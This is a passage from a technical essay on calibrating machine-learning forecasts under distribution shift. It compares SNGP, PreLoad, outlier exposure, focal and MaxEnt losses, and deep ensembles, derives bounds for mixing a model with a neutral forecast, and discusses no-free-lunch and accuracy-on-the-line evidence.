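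A temperature that varies with the input can leave familiar forecasts alone. SNGP, the network by the researchers who gave the weather-chatbot example, calculates such a temperature from the input's position among the training examples. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, describe the procedure. For two labels it works as follows:

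1. At each training step, estimate the most that each hidden layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. If this exceeds a chosen limit, scale the matrix down to the limit.
2. Replace the output layer with D cosine features of the hidden representation h, Φ = κ√(2/D) cos(Wh + b). Keep W and b at random values, and learn only the weights β that turn these features into log-odds.
3. Train the network as usual on log-loss, with a penalty on large values of β.
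4. In the last pass through the training data, add up p(1 − p)ΦΦᵀ over all examples, where p is the network's forecast. Add a constant multiple of the identity matrix and invert the total to get the covariance Σ of β.
5. For a new input, compute the mean log-odds m = Φᵀβ and the variance v = ΦᵀΣΦ, and forecast the sigmoid of m/√(1 + πv/8).

The cosine features approximate a Gaussian process with a local kernel. As an input's representation moves away from those of the training examples, the mean logit m approaches zero and its variance v approaches its maximum, apart from small periodic ripples from the cosines. With m fixed at 3, raising v from 0.5 to 20 lowers the forecast from 0.94 to 0.73.

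Step 1 is meant to keep distances in the hidden representation meaningful. Many modern networks are built from residual blocks, which each add a correction to their input. If the correction never changes by more than α times the change in the input, with α below 1, then L blocks keep every distance between (1 − α)^L and (1 + α)^L times its original size. For ten blocks and an α of 0.5, distances can shrink a thousandfold or grow 58-fold, so the guarantee prevents them from shrinking to zero but still lets them become very small. Liu and colleagues accept that distances cannot and should not be preserved exactly, because a tight limit would stop the network from learning. They tune the limit on validation data.

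SNGP was tested on clean and corrupted photographs, including those in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of ten ordinary networks, and the SNGP ensemble averages those of several SNGP networks.

| Data | Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Log-loss, clean | Log-loss, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 95.8% | 79.0% | 0.183 | 1.042 |
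| | SNGP | 95.7% | 79.3% | 0.149 | 0.745 |
| | Deep ensemble | 96.4% | 80.4% | 0.124 | 0.768 |
| | SNGP ensemble | 96.4% | 81.1% | 0.114 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain network | 80.4% | 55.0% | 0.941 | 2.663 |
| | SNGP | 80.3% | 55.3% | 0.761 | 1.919 |
| | Deep ensemble | 82.5% | 57.6% | 0.674 | 2.078 |
| | SNGP ensemble | 82.5% | 58.2% | 0.635 | 1.752 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 76.2% | 40.5% | 0.939 | 3.21 |
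| | SNGP | 76.1% | 41.1% | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| | Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 44.9% | 0.857 | 2.82 |
| | SNGP ensemble | 78.1% | 44.9% | 0.851 | 2.77 |

SNGP reduced log-loss on corrupted images by 0.30 nats on CIFAR-10, 0.74 on CIFAR-100 and 0.18 on ImageNet. It also reduced log-loss slightly on clean images, with almost no change in accuracy, so the hedge did no visible harm on these datasets.

Some of this gain may come from a better overall temperature rather than from a temperature that grows with distance. Liu and colleagues chose the overall scale κ by minimising log-loss on held-out familiar data, and they note that it acts much like a temperature. They didn't test a plain network with temperature scaling, which would separate the two effects. The lower loss on clean images suggests that the plain networks were overconfident even on familiar data.

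The new output layer accounted for most of the improvement on the images. Removing the limit on the hidden weights raised log-loss on corrupted images from 0.745 to 0.761 on CIFAR-10 and left it practically unchanged on CIFAR-100. Using the limit with an ordinary output layer gave slightly better results on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse ones on CIFAR-100.

On a language task, the two changes lowered log-loss only when used together. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 kinds, then tested it on a mix of in-scope requests and out-of-scope ones, which fit none of those kinds. The log-loss was 3.56 for the plain network, 3.59 with only the new output layer and 1.22 for SNGP. Accuracy on the in-scope requests was 96.5% for the plain network and 96.6% for SNGP. These losses are hard to compare with the image results because the out-of-scope requests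 have no correct label.

In the same study, IsoMax+ was good at detecting unfamiliar images but gave poor probabilities. It bases its forecasts on distances to a typical point for each class, and it was the best single network at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it was as accurate as SNGP, but its log-loss was 1.276, worse than the plain network's.

### An extra class that grows with distance

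A network can also move probability to an extra class meaning "none of these". Far from the data, though, an ordinary class's score may grow faster than the extra class's, leaving the extra class with little probability. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, design the extra class's score to grow fastest.

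Let G be the vector of values in the last hidden layer. An ordinary class has the score w·G + b. PreLoad adds an extra class with the score w·G² + b, where G² squares each value separately and every weight in the extra class's w is positive. Training minimises the log-loss on batches of familiar images with their labels, plus a weighted log-loss on batches of unrelated images labelled as the extra class.

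As the hidden values grow, their squares eventually exceed any linear score. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can then approach a probability of 1. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class becomes the most probable in almost every direction, as long as no two rows of slopes in the hidden layer's linear regions are identical.

The switch can come late and abruptly. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single value g, the two ordinary classes have scores of 2g and 0, and the extra class has a score of 0.1g² − 5. The extra class then has a probability of less than one in a million at g = 10, 0.7% at g = 20 and 99.9% at g = 25. Between the training data and g = 20, the network is as overconfident as before, unless training on outlying images has lowered its confidence there. The proof also gives no guarantee for a network whose last hidden layer stays bounded,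 as it does after layer normalization, because the squares are then bounded too.

To score such a forecast when the input belongs to an ordinary class, we have to decide what to do with the extra probability. If we leave it on the extra class, the log-loss at g = 25 is 7.5 nats when the favoured ordinary label is correct. If we delete the extra class and rescale the rest, we recover the original forecast exactly, which removes the hedge. If we divide the extra probability equally among the ordinary classes, each ends up with a probability of about one half at g = 25, and the loss is 0.69 nats. This last choice is the mixture rule from the minimax analysis, with the extra class's probability used as the probability that the input lies outside the training domain.

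Rashid and colleagues evaluated detection and calibration, so we can't tell from their results how much log-loss the method saves. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing corruption, PreLoad applied to an already trained network had a lower calibration error than the plain network. An extra class with an ordinary linear score did poorly. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest this may be because corrupted photographs resemble the outlying images used in training, so the extra class gets probability that should have gone to the correct label.

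### Outliers and entropy in training

Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and teaches the network to give them equal probabilities on a collection of unrelated inputs. Each training step draws a batch of familiar examples and a batch of outliers, computes the usual log-loss on the first, and adds a multiple λ of

−(1/K) Σ ln q_k

averaged over the second, where q_k is the forecast for class k. This is the expected log-loss when the label is drawn at random from the K classes. The method thus amounts to telling the network that labels are random wherever the outliers lie.

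A formula that is too rigid will then get worse on familiar inputs. The formula in the running example has only one slope, and adding outliers at x = 6 and x = −6 with λ = 0.1 lowers the best value of that slope from 1.5 to about 0.27. The forecast at x = 6 drops from 0.99988 to 0.83, but the forecast at x = 2, which was correct, also drops, from 0.953 to 0.63. Large networks are flexible enough to change their forecasts near the outliers without changing the others, so they may also leave their forecasts unchanged in regions that the outliers don't cover.

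Rashid and colleagues show this second effect. They trained networks with outlier exposure on 300,000 assorted images and tested them on noise multiplied by 10,000. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the network trained on handwritten digits accepted 57% of this noise as familiar, and the networks trained on four other collections accepted 99% or more. In a two-dimensional example, confidence fell just outside the data and rose again farther away. On ordinary image corruptions, however, outlier exposure had one of the lowest calibration errors among the methods they compared.

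Other methods change the loss on familiar examples and need no outliers. Focal loss multiplies each example's log-loss by 1 − q, or a power of it, where q is the probability given to the correct label. With the factor 1 − q, raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers log-loss by 0.095 nats but focal loss by only 0.010, so training pushes the network less strongly toward extreme probabilities.

Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a true probability of 0.8, a forecast of 0.69 minimizes the expected focal loss, but its expected log-loss is 0.03 nats above the minimum. Focal loss therefore hedges near the data as well as far from it. In practice this may still help on familiar inputs, because large networks trained on log-loss tend to fit their training labels almost perfectly, which makes their forecasts too extreme.

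Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024), in *MaxEnt Loss*, add constraints from the training set to focal loss. The version that constrains the mean has four steps:

1. Number the classes, and compute the average class number in the training set and for each class separately.
2. Before training, solve numerically for a multiplier that sets the strength of the constraints.
3. For each training example, compute the average class number under the network's forecast. Add the multiplier times its differences from the two averages in step 1 to the focal loss.
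4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total, and repeat.

The overall average pulls forecasts toward the training frequencies, while the average for the example's own class keeps them informative. When Neo and colleagues used only the overall average, the networks became underconfident under mild shift. A second version constrains the variance of the class number, and a third constrains both the average and the variance. But class numbers are usually arbitrary. Swapping the numbers for "cat" and "truck" changes the average of a forecast split between "cat" and "dog", although the forecast expresses the same uncertainty.

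The tests used corrupted photographs and three collections with natural shifts (tissue slides, wildlife photographs from new cameras, and satellite images). The percentages are for the version with the mean constraint.

| Shifted data | Accuracy, log-loss training | Accuracy, MaxEnt | Calibration error, log-loss training | Calibration error, MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 77.9 | 77.1 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
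| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 52.5 | 52.7 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, corrupted | 25.2 | 22.0 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| Tissue slides | 81.7 | 82.7 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 52.2 | 53.9 | 30.6 | 20.0 |
| Satellite images | 64.9 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 5.6 |

Calibration error fell in all six cases, but this doesn't establish how much log-loss fell. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the network also lost three points of accuracy, which could cancel part of the gain. Plain focal loss already achieved much of the improvement on CIFAR-10, with a calibration error of 9.3. On the satellite images its error was 33.1, so the improvement there came from the constraints. Neo and colleagues warn that the method assumes classes occur as often as they do in the training set, and would probably do badly if those frequencies changed greatly.

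They also fitted a temperature after training with each of the three versions. On the natural shifts, where the validation images were also shifted, this lowered calibration error in all nine cases. On the artificially corrupted images it did so in only five of nine, and on CIFAR-100 with the mean constraint it raised the error from 6.3% to 11.1%. Adding a second hedge can make predictions too cautious, especially when the engineer has no shifted labels for choosing its size.

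### Averaging separately trained networks

A deep ensemble requires no new layer or loss function. An engineer trains several networks on the whole training set from different random starting weights, then averages their probabilities for each new input. The average is as confident as the individual networks when their predictions agree, but moves toward a neutral value when they differ.

On any data, the log-loss of an averaged probability is never higher than the average of the separate log-losses, because minus the logarithm is a convex function. If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204, while the averaged forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The ensemble may still do worse than its best member, and it may also do worse than a neutral forecast, as it did on Criteo.

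Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Doubling the number of filters in each layer of a single network did not help under moderate or strong shift, so the ensemble's gain did not come simply from using more weights.

An ensemble remains overconfident where its members make the same confident mistake. In two-dimensional tests by Liu and colleagues, ten networks disagreed near the boundary between the classes but agreed far from the data, where their average was as overconfident as any one of them. This explains why combining SNGP with an ensemble gave the lowest log-loss on corrupted images in all three image datasets. SNGP lowers each network's confidence far from the data, and averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree.

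Ensembles were also the strongest method overall in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, and that result has held up better than the ranking of the other methods. A single SNGP network later beat an ordinary ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, though not on ImageNet. On corrupted ImageNet images, dropout had a higher log-loss than the plain network in the 2019 comparison but a lower one in the 2022 comparison (2.96 against 3.21). Stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight, was the best method on strongly shifted MNIST digits but had a log-loss of 7.48 on Criteo, where it was too hard to train.

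Nearly all of these networks learned a single task from scratch, and BERT is much smaller than current language models. Recent work also suggests that the rankings may not carry over unchanged. The 2026 study of sleep scoring did not settle whether averaging reliably helps under shift. Post-training worsened calibration in the language models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues examined, so a temperature fitted to the pretrained model would then be out of date. Another obstacle is that an ensemble of ten needs ten times the computing and storage of a single model.

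The guarantee about averaged probabilities holds for models of any size or type, and a temperature fitted on familiar data has the same weakness in all of them. But the savings in log-loss have to be measured again for each kind of model.

### Missed changes, unsuitable outliers and accuracy gains

A hedge based on distance works only if the distance increases as the forecasts become less reliable. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may discard everything irrelevant to that task and give a fox almost the same hidden representation as a dog. Researchers call this feature collapse, and SNGP limits its hidden weights to try to prevent it.

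Sometimes inputs stay close to the training data even though the network's predictions have become unreliable. On Criteo, the network sorts every category into one of a fixed number of buckets, so a random new category often looks like one the network knows well. Each value may be familiar even though the values no longer predict the click. In the skin-lesion example, the missing surgical ink changes few pixels but removes the evidence the classifier relied on. Conversely, a photograph taken in dim light can be far from the training images in pixel values but still easy to recognise, and a hedge there only adds to the log-loss.

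Training outliers can likewise be too different from later inputs, as with the multiplied noise, or too similar to valid inputs, as with corrupted photographs. The best outliers would resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive, but someone who already had labeled examples of those inputs could train on them directly.

Log-loss can also fall because a method predicts more labels correctly, which is welcome but is not evidence for the hedge. A rough yardstick is the log-loss of a forecaster who always gives the favoured class a probability equal to the accuracy A and spreads the rest evenly over the other K − 1 classes:

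−A ln A − (1 − A) ln(1 − A) + (1 − A) ln(K − 1)

The change in this quantity estimates how much a gain in accuracy alone lowers log-loss. The next table gives this estimate for the corrupted images in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

| Corrupted data | Method | Gain in accuracy over plain network | Estimated value of that gain | Actual reduction in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 0.3 points | 0.01 | 0.30 |
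| | Deep ensemble | 1.4 points | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 0.3 points | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| | Deep ensemble | 2.6 points | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | SNGP | 0.6 points | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| | Deep ensemble | 4.4 points | 0.29 | 0.39 |

On the CIFAR images, nearly all of the reduction in log-loss came from better probabilities. On ImageNet, greater accuracy could account for about three quarters of the ensemble's gain. The estimate probably overstates accuracy's share, because when a real network's top prediction is wrong, it usually gives the correct class more than an even share of the remaining probability.

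The plain CIFAR-10 network was so overconfident on corrupted images that assigning 79% to its predicted class every time, and spreading the other 21% evenly over the remaining classes, would have lowered its log-loss from 1.04 to 0.98. This constant forecast doesn't distinguish easy images from difficult ones, but only someone who knew the network's accuracy on corrupted images could have made it.

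### Checking a hedge at each distance

An average over all test inputs can hide a hedge that helps far from the data and hurts close to it, or one that does nothing where it is needed. Anyone with labelled examples of a plausible shift can check for this:

1. Choose the neutral forecast, the distance measure and every setting of the hedge without using the test labels.
2. Sort the test inputs into bins by distance from the training data.
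3. In each bin, compute the average log-loss of the original model, the neutral forecast and the hedged forecast, along with the accuracy.
4. Add the original model with one temperature fitted on familiar data. The hedge should beat this too, or else its use of distance has gained nothing.
5. For each input, subtract one method's loss from another's, and use the spread of these differences to judge whether the average difference could be due to chance.

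Here is an invented result for the running example. The hedge divides the log-odds by 1, 2, 4 and 8 at the four distances.

| Input x | Hit rate | Model | Neutral forecast | Hedged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.3% | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 50% | 7.50 | 0.69 | 1.08 |

The hedge adds no log-loss at x = 2, and at x = 4 and x = 6 it has lower loss than both the model and a forecast of one half. At x = 10 its loss is more than 6 nats below the model's but still above that of one half, so it should shrink the forecast further. If the model had the lowest loss in a far bin, the pattern would have held there and the hedge would be too strong.

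Far bins need many examples because a few confident mistakes dominate the average. At x = 6, a hundred test inputs are enough to show that the model is worse than the neutral forecast. They are too few to show clearly that the hedged forecast is better than the neutral one, because its advantage is only 0.14 nats, with a standard error of 0.09. Four hundred inputs would halve the standard error.

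Repeating the check with a distance measure that the hedge doesn't use helps to find inputs on which the hedge failed. If the hedge relies on hidden representations, the second measure could be the unfamiliarity score that Kang and colleagues obtained from a classifier trained to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. When the hedge's own measure doesn't detect a change, unreliable inputs end up in the nearest bin, where they raise the log-loss without any sign that distance is involved. Sorting the inputs by the second measure can reveal this group.

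## What hedging costs when the extrapolation is right

A hedge raises log-loss wherever the fitted pattern continues to hold, as on Liu and Ziebart's nursery data, where both rival methods beat the robust classifier. The table shows how large the increase is in the running example, where the formula gives log-odds of 9 at x = 6. It compares this raw forecast with the average over plausible slopes from MacKay's formula, a mixture that puts 80% of the weight on the model and 20% on a forecast of one half, and a constant forecast of one half.

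| Forecast at x = 6 | Probability of label 1 | Log-loss if the label is 1 | Log-loss if the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.99988 | 0.0001 | 9.00 |
| Averaged | 0.986 | 0.014 | 4.24 |
| Mixture | 0.900 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| One half | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If the true log-odds are 9, the averaged forecast's log-loss is 0.014 nats higher than the raw forecast's. The difference is 0.10 nats for the mixture and 0.69 for a forecast of one half. These differences add up over many forecasts. A gambler who bets at even money according to the raw forecast almost doubles their capital with each correct forecast, while one who uses the mixture multiplies it by 1.8. After ten correct forecasts in a row, the second gambler has 35% as much as the first.

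The next table gives the average log-loss at several hit rates.

| Hit rate | Raw | Averaged | Mixture | One half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.108 | 0.693 |
| 99% | 0.090 | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| 95% | 0.450 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.437 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 1.800 | 0.860 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 2.700 | 1.283 | 0.764 | 0.693 |

The raw forecast is the best of the four only if it misses less than about once in 330 cases. The averaged forecast is best for hit rates between 95.5% and 99.7%, the mixture is best between 73.2% and 95.5%, and a forecast of one half is best below that. A learner that always retreats to one half does much worse than it could even at some hit rates that count as a partial failure of the model. At 90%, its log-loss is 0.37 nats per forecast higher than the mixture's.

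### A limit on the mixture's extra loss

Let m(y) be the probability that the model gives to label y, and n(y) the probability from the neutral forecast. With weight w on the model, the mixture is

q(y) = w · m(y) + (1 − w) · n(y)

Neither term is negative, so q(y) is at least as large as each of them. Taking minus the logarithm gives two limits:

−ln q(y) ≤ −ln m(y) − ln w

−ln q(y) ≤ −ln n(y) − ln(1 − w)

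The mixture's loss therefore exceeds the model's by at most −ln w and the neutral forecast's by at most −ln(1 − w). These limits hold for every label, not only on average, and for any model, any neutral forecast and any number of classes. With w = 0.8, they are 0.22 and 1.61 nats per prediction. At x = 6, the mixture's loss after a hit is only 0.105 nats higher than the model's, because the neutral forecast also gives label 1 some probability. After a miss, the mixture's loss is almost the full 1.61 nats higher than the neutral forecast's.

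Dividing the log-odds by a constant does not limit the loss in this way. At x = 12 the model's log-odds are 18, so halving them still leaves a loss of 9 nats when the prediction is wrong, while the mixture's loss stays at 2.30 nats.

A weight of 0.95 changes the limits to 0.05 and 3.00 nats, and a weight of 0.99 changes them to 0.01 and 4.61 nats. Choosing a weight is like buying insurance, where a small regular payment protects against a rare large loss. Ortega also describes the added loss from a learner's hedge in terms of insurance, and doesn't single out any level of cover as the right one.

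### Learning w from earlier shifts

Suppose an engineer has labelled inputs from earlier shifts, such as patients at hospitals that joined after training. The engineer can compute m(y) and n(y) for each label and choose the w with the lowest average value of −ln q(y). That average is convex in w, so the search is easy. If the model always gives its favoured label a probability of f, the neutral forecast is one half and the hit rate is h, the best weight is

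w = (h − ½) / (f − ½)

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. At x = 6, a hit rate of 80% gives a weight of 0.60, and a hit rate of 95% gives 0.90. Fitting a separate w for each range of distances lets the weight fall as inputs become less familiar.

A shift can also affect all its inputs together, so that the pattern either holds for all of them in the new hospital or fails for all of them. The weight w should then start at the probability that the pattern holds, and Bayes's rule updates it by multiplying the odds w/(1 − w) by m(y)/n(y) for each new label. At x = 6, a hit doubles the odds and a miss divides them by about 4,050, so it takes twelve hits to offset one miss.

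Updating w turns the limit on extra log-loss per prediction into a limit on the total. The updated forecasts give a whole sequence of labels a probability equal to w times the model's probability for that sequence plus (1 − w) times the neutral one, where w is the starting weight. The proof above then applies to the sequence as if it were a single label. If w starts at 0.8 and the pattern holds, the hedge adds at most 0.22 nats over the entire shift. A mixture with w fixed at 0.8 adds more than that by the third hit.

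When the engineer updates between only two candidates and the extrapolation has a steady hit rate of 80%, the misses drive its weight to zero and the average loss to 0.69 nats. A fixed weight of 0.60 would achieve 0.50 nats. The engineer can avoid this extra loss by adding a few fixed mixtures to the list of candidates.

The number of earlier shifts limits how precisely we can estimate the chance that a pattern survives a new one. If the pattern survived in eight of ten earlier shifts, the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.13, even if each shift contained a million inputs.

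Labels may also arrive late or never. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted inputs from how often different networks agree, and this estimate could stand in for the hit rate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of this general kind, which predict performance after a shift, and found that they fail when the test groups involve a strong spurious correlation (a feature that accompanies the label in some data but not in others). In that case the model's hit rate is likely to drop and a low w matters most. On groups without a strong spurious correlation (images of a single kind of object in different artistic styles), the predictions of five methods had an average rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 with actual performance.

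### Why distance alone cannot supply w

The labels around x = 6 may follow 1.5x or be coin flips, and the training data and test inputs can be identical in both cases. Any distance computed from them is then the same, but the best weight is 1 if the pattern holds and 0 if the labels are coin flips. Choosing a weight for a given distance therefore requires judging which case is more common.

David Wolpert proved a much more general version, one of the "no free lunch" theorems, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, when error is measured only on inputs outside the training set, the first of any two learning algorithms does better for as many possible truths as the second. This holds even if the first is cross-validation, which picks the algorithm with the lowest error on held-out data, and the second picks the one with the highest. The reason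 is that every labelling of the unseen inputs that makes a guess correct at some input can be paired with one that differs only at that input and makes the guess wrong.

Wolpert stated the result for losses such as the zero-one loss, which counts errors. Under log-loss, forecasts no longer tie. If every labelling of unseen inputs is equally likely, each binary label is a coin flip, so a forecast of one half has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, compared with 4.50 for the raw forecast at x = 6. This doesn't prove that hedging is right, because the same argument would recommend one half even at x = 2 for any value that the training set missed. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects to the setup. Wolpert requires the training and test sets to be disjoint, which makes their labels completely independent, and the post calls that "strange".

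The theorem therefore means that an engineer needs an assumption about the world to choose between hedging and extrapolating. Learning w from earlier shifts also requires assuming that the next shift will resemble them. The evidence for that assumption is its past success. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) describes out-of-sample induction as having proven very successful in science and, as cross-validation, in machine learning. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) also discusses "free lunch" theorems, which give grounds for preferring some algorithms in advance.

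The ambiguity arises in practice too. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a hypothetical coffee-making robot that trained on uncluttered counters and then meets one with a vase on it. The robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut's group studied a similar case in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

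They then let the agent hand control to a mentor when an input seemed unfamiliar. Two established detectors, one based on an ensemble and one that draws a boundary around familiar inputs, did no better than asking for help at random. A simple threshold on the agent's confidence in its next action did better, though Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best. He suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors are usually used to detect. A weight based on the detectors' distances would have stayed high where the learned goal was wrong.

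### Physical laws

The case for extrapolating at full strength is strongest when the prediction comes from a physical law. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Observers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Someone who had shrunk the prediction toward a uniform distribution over the sky would have had a much higher log-loss and might not have looked for the planet.

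A hedger can reply that the same reasoning later failed. Le Verrier also explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet nearer the Sun, but there is no such planet. Newton's law is slightly wrong there, and general relativity accounts for the difference. More importantly, Newton's law had already succeeded in many extrapolations, which justified giving it a weight near 1 in a mixture. With a weight of 0.99, the hedge adds at most 0.01 nats to the log-loss of each prediction, and the log-loss of a two-label forecast is at most 5.3 nats.

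That weight applies to the law, but a network trained on data that obey the law may not have learned it. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a central point. One ensemble had the symmetry built in, so its output depended only on distance. It stayed accurate at angles absent from training, with an error of 0.046 compared with 0.049 before. At distances absent from training, its error was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for an ordinary ensemble.

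The ordinary networks made nearly the same predictions at those new distances, and the ratio of their disagreement to their error was only 0.09. They all extended a straight line in the same direction, so a hedge based on their disagreement would hardly have changed the forecast. Full-strength extrapolation was justified across angles, where the symmetry guaranteed it. Rocha and colleagues conclude that the boundary of justified extrapolation can be identified only from the network's architecture, not from its uncertainty estimates.

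### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Many learned patterns survive moderate shifts, though most are not laws. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on familiar and shifted test sets. It plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which applies the inverse of the normal distribution function and so stretches the ends near 0% and 100%.

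The points often fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a new collection built the same way, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. It explained 99.6% for 219 ImageNet models tested on a similar reproduction, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

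This is a serious argument against a strong hedge. If better performance on familiar data reliably brings better performance on shifted data, much of what the models learned must carry over. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which two classes form round Gaussian clouds, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. With many input variables, that movement hardly affects a given linear classifier, so the shift multiplies the probit of every model's accuracy by about the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, which they used in a simulation, 95% accuracy on familiar data becomes 87.5% after the shift. A model that gave its favoured label 0.95 every time would then have a log-loss of 0.42 nats, slightly above the 0.38 for the best constant confidence and well below the 0.69 for always forecasting one half.

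A hedger can reply that the lines describe accuracy and don't limit confidence. A model with the same 87.5% accuracy but log-odds of 9 on every input would have a log-loss of 1.13 nats. The lines also show that accuracy usually drops under a shift, so a model that remains as confident as before becomes overconfident. If older models have established the line for a shift, the hedger can use it to learn w, because a new model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its hit rate on the shifted data.

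That works only where a line exists, and Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new one. For CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as their theory would suggest.

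Later work found that accuracy on new data can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained only the last layer of ten networks trained on Camelyon17, varying the random seed and the number of passes through the data. Within nearly every network, versions with higher accuracy on familiar slides tended to have lower accuracy on slides from the new hospital. The pattern vanished when they pooled the ten networks and kept only versions with the same number of passes, which helps to explain why earlier studies had missed it. They found inverse correlations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

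A positive correlation across a whole dataset can also hide negative correlations within parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The models' accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of +0.86 with their accuracy on 71,433 images from a new source, but −0.60 with their accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of those images.

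An algorithm chose that subset to make the correlation as low as possible, so it is weak evidence about the correlation in a typical group of images. But the search and the final test used different models, and neither random subsets nor the most frequently misclassified images gave a strong negative correlation. Such subsets also varied widely in size. On a set of sketches, the largest with a clear negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

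*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most leading test sets show the positive trend because they contain no harmful change in spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to reverse the trend.

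These exceptions weaken the argument against hedging, but they don't show that hedging is better. A negative correlation means that the model that does better on familiar data does worse on shifted data. Both models may still be right often enough to beat the neutral forecast.

### Averaged human forecasts

Groups of people provide the clearest evidence of too much hedging. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, analysed the first year of a forecasting study in which 1,973 people estimated the probabilities of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The researchers combined the estimates for each question and then transformed the result p to

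p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This multiplies the log-odds by a, so a value above 1 pushes probabilities away from 0.5 instead of shrinking them toward it. With a = 2.43, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.89. The table gives the value of a with the best Brier score over 80 two-option questions, separately for people who rated their expertise on the question as high and as low.

| Self-rated expertise | Combined by | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
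|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Baron and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that averaging probabilities pulls the result toward one half, which also happens when a single forecaster averages over models. The median avoids this pull but still needed a correction, so they propose, as a second explanation, that each forecaster hedges against missing information. In their model, a forecaster starts from a prior centred on log-odds of zero and so multiplies the log-odds suggested by the evidence by some c below 1. Setting a to 1/c undoes this. The medians imply a c of 0.56 for the self-rated experts and 0.43 for the others, who presumably thought they were missing more.

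On this account, it is sensible for each person to hedge, and Baron and colleagues stress that doing so may improve the individual's own score. The group's forecast needs less hedging because its members hold different evidence. If five forecasters start from even odds and each has independent evidence worth log-odds of 1, each should forecast 0.73, so their average is also 0.73. Someone with all five pieces of evidence should forecast 0.993.

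The best argument for hedging even when an ensemble's five networks agree is that they learned from the same training set, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent predictions. The inverse-square experiment supports this argument, because making the ensemble more extreme when its members agreed would have increased its confidence where all the networks were making the same mistake.

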